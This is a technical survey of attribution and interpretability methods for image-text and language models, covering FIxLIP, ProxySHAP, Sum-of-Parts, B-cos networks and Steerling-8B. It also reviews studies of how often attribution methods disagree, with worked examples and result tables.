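This quantity is called p-faithfulness, although it measures error, so lower values are better. The weights correspond to keeping each token with probability p. At p = 0.5, every mask counts equally. A higher p gives more weight to masks that keep most of the input, which are closer to normal images and captions.

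A pair surrogate also shows why single scores depend on the masks. Baniecki and colleagues prove that a token's single score is eᵢ plus p times the sum of its pair scores. For "never", that is −1 + 3p, which gives −0.1 at p = 0.3, +0.5 at p = 0.5, +1.1 at p = 0.7 and +2, the leave-one-out score, at p = 1. The interaction is 3 at every p.

FIxLIP saves computation by masking images and captions separately. CLIP encodes the two independently, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions need only 2,000 encodings but give a million similarity scores. These scores carry less information than a million independent samples would, but the procedure still ran the model about 20 times faster and was five times faster overall. This saving isn't available for models that mix image and text inside their layers.

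The number of pairs is still a problem. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 text tokens give 226 features and 25,425 pairs. Of these, 5,880 link a patch to a text token, 19,110 link two patches, and 435 link two text tokens. For large inputs, FIxLIP can keep just the pairs that link a patch to a text token, or select the 72 features with the largest single scores and fit their 2,556 pairs. The second option would miss pairs of features that matter only together.

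On 1,000 captioned images from MS-COCO, FIxLIP did better than the other methods in insertion and deletion tests. It did better with p = 0.7 while less than half of the input was missing, and with p = 0.3 when more was missing. Its faithfulness fell as the number of tokens rose.

Another test combined four pictures into one image and named one to four of the objects in the caption. It measured how much of the total score was positive in the right picture or negative elsewhere:

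| Method on CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP and Shapley values give each token a single score, so they fail with several objects because they cannot assign different regions to different words. XCLIP, which scores only patch–word pairs, did best with two or more objects but poorly on insertion and deletion tests. A method can therefore link words to the expected objects without predicting the model's output well.

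The smallest SigLIP-2 model scored between 0.89 and 0.90 on this test, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for CLIP. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that SigLIP-2 is easier to explain faithfully, but it may just be better at matching words to objects. The expected match is also not always the true one. In one of their examples, the caption mentions a doll, but the strongest interaction was between "doll" and a patch of the image with the word "dollar" on it.

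### Correcting the surrogate

SPEX, ProxySPEX and FIxLIP all report the interactions of a surrogate, which may differ from those of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, make this criticism of ProxySPEX, and add that discarding small coefficients costs accuracy. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits boosted trees but calculates the trees' interaction indices exactly, without going through the Fourier transform. It can then use the fact that

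index of v = index of surrogate + index of (v − surrogate)

The second term is a correction, which ProxySHAP estimates from the surrogate's errors on the masks it has already run.

Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and earlier estimators, often by orders of magnitude. In many of the tests on tables, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which favours a surrogate of the same kind. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP's advantage also held for transformers and other models.

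The correction helps mainly when there are few features. Its random error can grow as n^(k−1) for interactions of k features, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mostly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. They tested ProxySHAP on 200 image–caption pairs with CLIP, using 60 to 72 features and between 1,000 and 100,000 model runs. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and FIxLIP's original fitting method, but the correction took about ten times as long and brought no improvement. For inputs of this size, the recommended version therefore still reports the surrogate's interactions, though more accurately.

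*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) derives pair scores from AttnLRP instead of from masked runs. Its tests on eight Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, measure plausibility by checking whether the highest-scoring pairs include those that people marked, such as "vegan" and "honey butter" in a question about a recipe.

### Random masks and the original input

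A surrogate can fit a model's outputs on randomly masked inputs almost perfectly and still be wrong about the original input. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 if a certain sentence is present, and by another 1 if ten other sentences are all present. Under uniform masks, only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten sentences, so a surrogate that ignores them has an R² of 0.996. This surrogate predicts that removing one of the ten from the full text has no effect, but removing it halves the output from 2 to 1. If the masks keep each sentence with probability 0.9 instead, the same surrogate's R² falls to about −0.10.

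Keeping only the largest Fourier coefficients makes this kind of error more likely. The combined effect of the ten sentences is a single term in the Möbius form, but the Fourier transform spreads it over 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each. Keeping only the 200 largest would leave out most of them.

The removal test by Butler and colleagues is better evidence about the original input because it starts from the full text. They used each surrogate to choose a few features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them. Removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with LASSO. SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews, because it had too few runs to work well on the other datasets.

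Scoring interactions doesn't always improve results enough to justify the extra runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that a Llama model uses for mathematics. A method with one score per head did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX, which scores interactions, did with 500. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because it normally uses 5,000 evaluations in such experiments, but it also had only 96 heads to search, compared with 1,024 for the simpler method.

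### Reading a list of coefficients

Two hundred coefficients are few compared with 2ⁿ, but far too many to take in at a glance, and their signs are misleading. The Fourier coefficient of "never" is −1/4, although removing the word lowers the output by 2. To get the removal effect of feature i, a reader has to combine all the sets that contain it:

removal effect = 2 Σ_T (−1)^|T| F(T)

For "never", this is 2 × (1/4 + 3/4) = 2. In a long text, one word may belong to dozens of sets.

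Converting the coefficients to an interaction index solves the problem of signs but not of length. The conversion table by Butler and colleagues gives the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(T) for sets of every size, but the correct factor is (−2)^|T|, as in the paper by Kang and colleagues. With the table's formula, "never fails" would score −1.5 instead of 3.

Both teams acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. A program can use the whole list, for instance to predict which ten words to remove. A person could take the ten largest pairs and measure each interaction directly, by masking each feature alone and then both together in the original input. That takes at most 31 more runs, compared with the hundreds or thousands needed to find the pairs.

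## Can a model be built so that its group scores are faithful?

A surrogate is separate from the model it imitates, so its scores can always be wrong about that model. Some researchers avoid this by building models that calculate their predictions from the scores. You and colleagues call these self-attributing neural networks. Such a network computes an output for each of m groups of features and adds up the results:

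f(x) = c₁h(G₁) + c₂h(G₂) + … + cₘh(Gₘ)

Here h(Gᵢ) is the output for group i alone, and cᵢ is a weight that can depend on the input. A group's score is its term in the sum, cᵢh(Gᵢ).

Two earlier models used simple groups. BagNet (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) is an image network that scores fixed patches separately and combines the results. FRESH (Jain and colleagues, 2020) works on text, keeping the tokens that receive the most attention in one transformer and training a second transformer to predict from those tokens alone. Weiqiu You and colleagues argue that such models lose accuracy because the patterns that matter rarely fit fixed patches or a single group. Based on their theorems about matching groups to products of features, they built a model that learns its own groups.

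### Sum-of-Parts

Sum-of-Parts starts with an ordinary trained model, called the backbone, and adds two components:

1. The **group generator** reads the whole input. It uses attention to give every patch or token a weight, and the 20% with the highest weights form a group. Repeating this from different positions gives up to 20 groups, which may overlap.
2. The **backbone** runs once per group, with everything outside the group masked. Its weights stay frozen.
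3. The **group selector** compares the backbone's final internal vectors for all the groups and gives each group a weight. It uses sparsemax, a variant of softmax that sets many weights to exactly zero. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Only the generator and selector need training, and they learn from the ordinary task labels, so no one has to mark the correct groups. Gradients can't pass through the choice of which features go in a group, because each feature is either in or out. During training, You and colleagues therefore multiply each group's output by the attention on features inside the group minus the attention on features outside it. This moves attention towards groups that improve the prediction.

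The invented values below show how the model might score a photograph of a dog on a beach:

| Group | Backbone's logit for "dog" | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Legs and sand | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Sea | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Whole model | | 1.0 | 5.0 |

### Accuracy and test scores

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested Sum-of-Parts with a vision transformer on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, using one picture from each of 919 classes. They also tested it with BERT on MultiRC, where the model reads a passage and decides whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. For comparison, they turned standard attribution methods into self-attributing models by passing only the highest-scoring 20% of features to the backbone. They treated FRESH the same way on images, without training a second model.

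Results for ImageNet-S:

| Model | Error | Overlap with object | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 0.097 | – | – | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| SHAP, one group | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| LIME, one group | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | 0.314 | 0.626 | 0.595 |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.464 | 0.759 | 0.417 |

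Results for MultiRC, where overlap refers to the text that people marked as the reason for the answer:

| Model | Error | Overlap with marked text | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.318 | – | – | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.366 | 0.176 | 1.018 | 0.949 |
| RISE, one group | 0.366 | 0.150 | 0.961 | 0.832 |
| FRESH | 0.386 | 0.176 | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| SHAP, one group | 0.455 | 0.135 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
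| LIME, one group | 0.475 | 0.177 | 0.869 | 0.778 |

On images, Sum-of-Parts is the most accurate self-attributing model, but it makes nearly three times as many errors as the original model. On MultiRC, it ties with RISE in accuracy. It also runs the backbone up to 20 times per prediction.

The image comparison favours Sum-of-Parts, which can use many groups while the converted methods get only one. When You and colleagues varied the number of groups, accuracy stopped improving at five, and the error rate was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five. If the error with five groups is close to 0.267, the error with two is about 0.33, which is no better than SHAP or LIME with one. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using more of the image rather than from choosing better regions.

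The insertion and deletion scores are hard to compare because each row describes a different model. You et al. also adapted the tests to groups by growing or shrinking all the groups together in steps of 10%. They report results as a share of the model's normal probability, which is why one score exceeds 1. In the deletion test, wrong predictions get the worst score, which favors accurate models.

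On MultiRC, Sum-of-Parts had the worst deletion score of all twelve methods. You et al. argue that deletion favours models that depend on few features, which is also why f₂ scored better than f₁ in the earlier example. This is a sound objection to using deletion to compare models, but it doesn't explain why Sum-of-Parts had the best deletion score on ImageNet-S, where it also combines several groups.

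The groups' overlap with outlined objects measures plausibility. You et al. also blur the attention weights to make the groups more contiguous, which probably helps them match whole objects.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

You et al. describe the weighted sum as faithful by construction. Their fidelity test compares the model's prediction with the sum of its scores, and every self-attributing model has an error of zero. But any model can pass this test if we put the whole input into one group with a weight of 1. The sum is then exact but doesn't show which parts of the input mattered. An exact sum is informative only if the groups are small enough for a reader to interpret their outputs.

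Anyone can check a group's score in Sum-of-Parts by running the backbone on the group's patches alone and multiplying the output by the group's weight. The result is exactly what the group added to the prediction. The score doesn't show how the model chose the group or its weight. Suppose a picture contains a dog and a cat, and the generator selects the dog because of a leash in the background. The groups would show only the dog, although the leash determined which animal the model named. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar objection to models that select a passage and then predict from it, which is that both steps remain opaque because neural networks carry them out.

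The computation within each group is opaque too. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches, so a group contains about 39. The backbone can combine these patches in any way, and the group's score doesn't show which patches mattered.

A group's score also doesn't predict how much the output changes if we remove the group from the picture. In the dog example, the head has a score of 4, but if the other two groups keep their relative weights, removing it lowers the output by only 3, from 5 to 2. The weights must still add up to 1, so the remaining two become 0.6 and 0.4, and the output is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2. In practice, the generator would also choose new groups for the altered picture.

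Finally, the scores explain Sum-of-Parts, not the original model. The error rates imply that on at least 17% of ImageNet-S pictures, the original is right and Sum-of-Parts is wrong. The same caution applies to a network that You and colleagues studied with cosmologists, which estimates properties of the early universe from maps of matter. In the Sum-of-Parts version, regions with little matter contributed 50.7% on average to the estimate of the universe's matter density, compared with 34.0% for dense clusters. But this version had a squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.009 for the original network, so the original may rely on something else.

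### The leakage probe

The generator could also defeat the model's purpose by classifying the image itself and passing the class to the backbone through the shape of the mask. This is a realistic concern, since Zhang and McMillan's optimised masks could make a network predict almost any requested class from a black image. You et al. use masks that either keep a patch or remove it completely, because a faint copy of a patch could still carry information. They then trained probes to predict the label from the masks alone, a task where chance accuracy is 0.1%.

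| Source of the masks | Convolutional probe | Linear probe | Transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.10% | 2.62% | 0.07% |
| SHAP | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.38% | 3.41% | 0.10% |
| FullGrad | 13.40% | 2.95% | 0.16% |
| FRESH | 2.55% | 3.61% | 0.08% |

You et al. conclude from the convolutional probe that the masks do not leak the label. The linear probe, however, predicted the label at 26 times chance accuracy. An object's outline can reveal its class, so this could happen even if the generator only traces the object. The masks don't reliably identify the label, but they do contain some information about it. The disagreement between the probes also shows that failure by one kind of probe doesn't rule out leakage.

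Even if every probe performed at chance, the generator could still have determined the answer. In the picture with the dog and the cat, the mask's shape may not reveal the species, even though the patches it keeps determine the answer. One could test for this by changing the background outside all the groups and checking whether the generator switches to the cat. The probe also doesn't cover the selector's weights, which could be higher for whichever groups support a particular class.

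### Exact scores for single tokens

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, review other language models with explanations built in. They count a model as intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. They sort the designs into five families:

- computations with a readable mathematical form
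- internal values tied to named concepts
- separate subspaces for different kinds of information
- distinct modules, with a router that chooses among them
- networks trained to use few connections or units at a time

The Backpack language model gives every word a set of vectors for its possible meanings, and these vectors are the same in every context. It predicts from a weighted sum of them. A network that reads the whole context computes the weights. As in Sum-of-Parts, the sum is exact, but the choice of weights remains unexplained.

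Wang and colleagues adapted B-cos networks, originally designed for images, to text models such as BERT. They remove all constant terms and replace each linear operation with

output = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

where ŵ is a weight vector of length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input points in the same direction. During training, this rewards weights that align with useful patterns. For any particular input, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplied by the token embeddings, so the token scores add up exactly to the logit.

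A hand calculation shows that this exactness doesn't extend to removing features. Let x = (3, 4), ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the value used for images. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first feature gets all of this as its score, and the second gets zero. But removing the second feature raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

On real texts, the scores did well in removal tests. Their comprehensiveness on B-cos BERT was 64.2, 75.3 and 59.7 percentage points on three datasets, compared with 58.0, 70.1 and 44.9 for the best other method on the same model. The model's accuracy fell by about 1% on two of the datasets and by 4.21% on film reviews. Wang and colleagues write that their explanations were consistently more faithful than those of other methods. The one exception was a test that joined film reviews of different classes and measured how much credit fell on the right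 one, in which B-cos scored 70.3 and Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT scored 71.3.

In *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023) train a network to give meaningful outputs for any number of features and prove that its scores equal the Shapley values of its own output. The scores therefore reflect how the model responds to missing features, but they still can't represent an interaction between features separately.

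### Faithful to which changes?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. They define faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions, such as masking a token or changing an internal value. An attribution is faithful to that set if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement**: the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the set to within a tolerance ξ, so |actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
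- **Validity**: the model's training included the kinds of altered state that the interventions produce.

For a model to count as inherently interpretable, they also require that the scored quantities be used to compute the output, have accurate names, and account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

This definition lets us say exactly which changes a set of scores is faithful to. If a model's training included masked words, the leave-one-out scores for "never fails" would be perfectly faithful to masking either word alone, but not to masking both. Similarly, the scores in Sum-of-Parts predict what happens if we delete one group's term and hold the rest of the sum fixed, but not what happens if we mask that group in the picture and rerun the whole model.

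Steerling is trained to fill in masked text at many masking rates, and it generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens. Masked inputs therefore resemble its training data, as they did for RoBERTa in the 2023 experiments, which Andreas Madsen also led. When the team later trained Steerling to follow instructions, they masked tokens in the prompts as well as in the answers so that masked inputs would still resemble the training data.

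Madsen and colleagues, however, compute their token scores with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. Training includes the mask and the real token, but not the blends of their embeddings in between, although the paper says that the path between them consists of states seen in training. The paper also defines input attribution as the effect of masking a token, which integrated gradients doesn't generally equal. Measuring that effect directly would fit the definition better, but would require one model run per token.

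### Scores for concepts

Steerling also divides its prediction among concepts, which are directions in the model's internal vector and not parts of the input. Just before the unembedding, it writes the final vector as

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Because the unembedding is linear, every logit splits into the same three parts. The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which an automated system used to label the training text. The model learns roughly three times as many unknown concepts without labels. After the later stages of training, it uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position.

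This sum is exact by definition, since the residual is whatever the concepts leave over. We could divide the final vector of any language model this way, using any directions. The decomposition is useful only if the concepts account for most of the prediction and their names are right. To make the concepts account for more of the prediction, Madsen and colleagues randomly switch off the residual during training. The concepts then make up 87.6% of the total size of the three parts of the logit, averaged over predictions. But this figure includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could read. Removing the residual would have raised the figure to 100%, but the team kept it because the model became noticeably less capable without it.

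The evidence about names is encouraging but limited. In a study of 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted lists of characteristic words, giving automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50. That study tested the library, not the directions that Steerling learned. For the directions, a language model rated how well each concept's name fitted the tokens that the concept promotes most, and its ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5.

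A steering experiment supports the validity condition. After the main training run, adding a concept's direction to the internal vector often failed for less frequent concepts, and about a third never became active at any strength. The team attributed this to training, which had not included such changes. In a later comparison, adding short phases of training with injected concepts raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale of 0 to 2 and left benchmark results almost unchanged.

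### The cost in performance

Steerling trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The comparison models below have 7 or 8 billion parameters and used 2 to 16 times as much computing power:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
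| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

Madsen and colleagues say Steerling is within about 10% of these models on average. That is roughly right, although Steerling is nearly 16 percentage points behind OLMo 2. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability.

Smaller experiments isolate the concept module better. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across three orders of magnitude of computing power. The module changed the rate of improvement only slightly, and they conclude that interpretability reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. The module's size does become less of a problem in larger models, since it makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling. The performance trend is less certain because, as they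 acknowledge, the oversized module holds back their smallest models, which makes the later improvement look steeper than it is.

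## How far do methods disagree on the same model?

Most people who want attributions have an ordinary trained model and several methods to choose from, and the choice matters more when the methods' scores differ more. The raw scores are hard to compare because methods use different scales. For example, LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted function, while Shapley values divide up a total. Researchers therefore usually compare which features score highest, the signs of their scores, and how the features rank.

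### Measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and turned what they look for into measures, including these:

- **Top-k agreement**: the share of the k highest-scored features that two methods have in common, ignoring signs.
- **Sign agreement**: the share of the top k that both methods select and give the same sign.
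- **Rank agreement**: the share of the top k that both methods put in exactly the same position.
- **Rank correlation**: how similar the two orderings are over a whole set of features, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed.

Rank correlation has two common versions. For n features without ties, they are

Kendall's τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where C is the number of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks.

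Suppose two methods rank the words of "This film has superb acting but a rather thin plot" as follows:

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 1 |
| thin | 2 | 2 |
| but | 3 | 3 |
| acting | 4 | 10 |
| plot | 5 | 9 |
| film | 6 | 8 |
| rather | 7 | 7 |
| has | 8 | 6 |
| this | 9 | 5 |
| a | 10 | 4 |

Both methods pick the same top three words, so their top-3 agreement is 1 and a saliency map of those words would look the same for either method. But they rank only 24 of the 45 word pairs in the same order, so Kendall's τ is (24 − 21)/45 = 0.07. Spearman's ρ is 0.32.

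Kendall's τ can be low even when two methods agree on the most important tokens, especially in longer texts. If the methods agree exactly on the top three tokens and order the rest at random, τ averages 0.28 for 20 tokens but only 0.06 for 100. It can also be high when the methods disagree on the most important tokens. If two rankings of 100 tokens are identical except that the top three swap places with the next three, τ is above 0.99, although top-3 agreement is zero.

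Rank agreement is even stricter. If one method ranks an extra word first but otherwise keeps the other method's order, every other word moves down one place and rank agreement falls to zero.

A common measure for heat maps is the Jaccard index, which divides the area that both maps highlight by the total area that either highlights. It gives lower numbers than top-k agreement. Two maps that share 10 of their top 20 patches have a top-20 agreement of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of 10/30, or 0.33. Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves, and it can be high even for unrelated maps when none of the scores are negative. For example, two maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

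### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

In Jain and Wallace's LSTMs, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on one class of newsgroup posts to 0.47 on the hospital notes of patients without diabetes. Between attention and leave-one-out, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each token separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM's attention weights matched the input words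 poorly because each internal vector could contain information from the whole text.

They then held the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. They found such weights for many texts. Notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them reveal the diagnosis.

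In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. They argued that because a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, choosing weights separately for each text doesn't show that any real model would attend that way. They also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

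They therefore trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. The models managed this, but their attention patterns differed less from the original's than those found by the search. They then used each set of attention weights to guide a simple network that sees one token at a time. On long film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but the simple network's success with them doesn't show that the original model relied on those words.

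Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that equal attention weights worked almost as well as learned ones on two news datasets, where F1 fell by less than 0.01. They excluded those datasets from their later tests because attention can hardly explain a prediction that doesn't depend on it.

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention correlates better with the importance of a model's intermediate vectors than with the importance of its input tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that averaged attention works nearly as well as a fitted surrogate for some language models but not for others.

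In tests on transformer text classifiers, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared each method's ranking of tokens for the predicted class with its ranking for another class. The two rankings were nearly identical for raw attention and rollout (τ close to 1) but nearly unrelated for six other methods, including the paper's own (τ below 0.05). Because raw attention and rollout rank tokens almost the same way for both classes, they can't closely match both of another method's unrelated rankings, and their τ with that method can't average much more than 0.5 across the two classes.

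### Transformers and recurrent networks

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended the comparison to a transformer. They trained DistilBERT and an LSTM on two sets of film reviews and three sets of sentence pairs, with three training runs each, and explained 500 texts per dataset and run. For attention, they used rollout on DistilBERT and the raw weights on the LSTM. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two ways of estimating Shapley values, the first based on integrated gradients and the second on DeepLIFT. The table gives the lowest and highest average τ across the five datasets:

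| Methods compared | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and any other method | 0.05–0.27 | 0.01–0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.21–0.65 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00–0.15 | 0.17–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.25–0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.65–0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45–0.60 | 0.58–0.87 |

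Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is much lower on the transformer. This is true among the methods other than attention, but attention agreed with them about equally poorly on both models. Even integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which average gradients in much the same way, had a τ of about 0.5 on DistilBERT. For the other pairs, 0.5 is therefore a more realistic benchmark than 1, and most still fall far below it.

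Neely and colleagues also show why a low τ can be misleading. In one short film review, most methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average τ was 0.01. On long reviews, a τ of 0.1 or 0.2 is compatible with good agreement on the top few words, but on short ones, agreement on the top three alone would give a τ of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. In the set of short reviews, 11 of the 15 pairs of methods had a τ below 0.14 on DistilBERT, which suggests that the methods often disagreed about the most important words too.

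Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, because attention can't agree with all of them if they disagree with each other. They instead propose having people check whether explanations match human intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Tables, news and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used these methods to explain several models that predict criminal risk scores or loan risk, an LSTM that sorts news by topic, and ResNet-18, a convolutional image network.

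The risk-score data has only seven features, and the main comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so top-5 agreement can't fall below 0.6 and averages 0.71 by chance. The relatively high values that Krishna and colleagues report for this measure are therefore weak evidence of agreement. Rank correlation was more informative, and it was negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods.

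Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients. The first pair, which measures sensitivity, disagreed strongly with the second, which measures contribution.

On news text, Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. The plain gradient and gradient times input agreed on 61% of these words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Rank agreement, which counts a word only if both methods give it the same rank, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement about more than 90% of the top features, which overstates the problem because two methods can pick the same words but order them differently.

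Agreement between methods on photographs ranged from almost perfect to almost none. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions outlined in the dataset's annotations, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-k agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on the size of the features. But LIME and KernelSHAP also fit the same kind of surrogate model, so these results can't separate the effect of larger features from that of similar methods.

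Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as showing median rank correlations below 0.5, but the results range from 0.001 to 0.90, so a single figure describes them poorly.

### What practitioners do

Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They usually looked at the top five to ten features. One recalled a loan denial where one method gave a bankruptcy a positive score and another gave it a negative one.

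Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 participants from universities and companies, who saw pairs of explanations for the same risk score. The participants said 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is.

When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose the explanation they would rely on or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

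- a method's theory or publication date made it seem better (33%)
- an explanation matched their intuition (32%)
- LIME and SHAP seemed more suitable for tables (23%)

None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is particularly risky when looking for bias, because someone who expects a model to use criminal history may reject an accurate explanation showing that it relies on race.

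Of 19 practitioners who also described their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements between methods. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method; five had no clear way to decide; and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### When evaluations disagree

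Measuring faithfulness is better than choosing a favourite method, but evaluations also disagree about which methods are best. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) tested methods on three tasks and three kinds of model, including a BERT transformer, and found that gradient methods did best overall. *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) found that only two methods gave faithful explanations that matched human expectations. Gradient methods and attention gave inconsistent results, and Attanasio and colleagues questioned their value for detecting hate speech.

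These conclusions point in opposite directions, but they don't directly contradict each other. Atanasova and colleagues based their verdict on five properties:

- overlap with the words that people marked
- faithfulness, measured by masking the top-scored words
- how well the scores indicate the model's confidence
- whether models that compute similarly get similar explanations
- whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar explanations

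A method could rank first overall without matching human judgement best. The two studies also used different tasks, and a method that works for general sentiment may fail at detecting misogyny.

Scores for overlap with the words people marked are hard to compare, even within one study. In the tweets that Atanasova and colleagues used, people marked about 10 of every 20 tokens, compared with 56 of 835 in the film reviews. A random ranking would therefore have an average precision of about 0.49 on tweets and 0.07 on reviews. Software such as *ferret* (2022) makes such comparisons easier by running four attribution methods and six measures of faithfulness and plausibility on transformers, but it doesn't settle which measure to trust.

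Measures of faithfulness can also conflict on a single model. In Huang and Chan's corrected tests on Mistral-7B, the plain gradient and gradient times input tied for first on the test that kept high-scoring tokens, but took the last two places on the test that removed them. Across the eight attribution methods, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of about −0.5. Apart from ReAGent, the methods' scores on the first test were within 0.013 of each other, so their order there may mean little.

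### Vision transformers and language models

The pairwise figures from Krishna and colleagues and from Neely and colleagues come from small or older models: LSTMs, DistilBERT, models for tables and one image network, ResNet-18. None is a large generative model. A more recent study, *Position* (2026), compared five methods on three models of DNA sequences and found low rank correlations and low overlap among the top 20 positions. The result didn't depend on any one model. The low agreement may not carry over to ordinary text, because DNA has no words for a reader to recognise.

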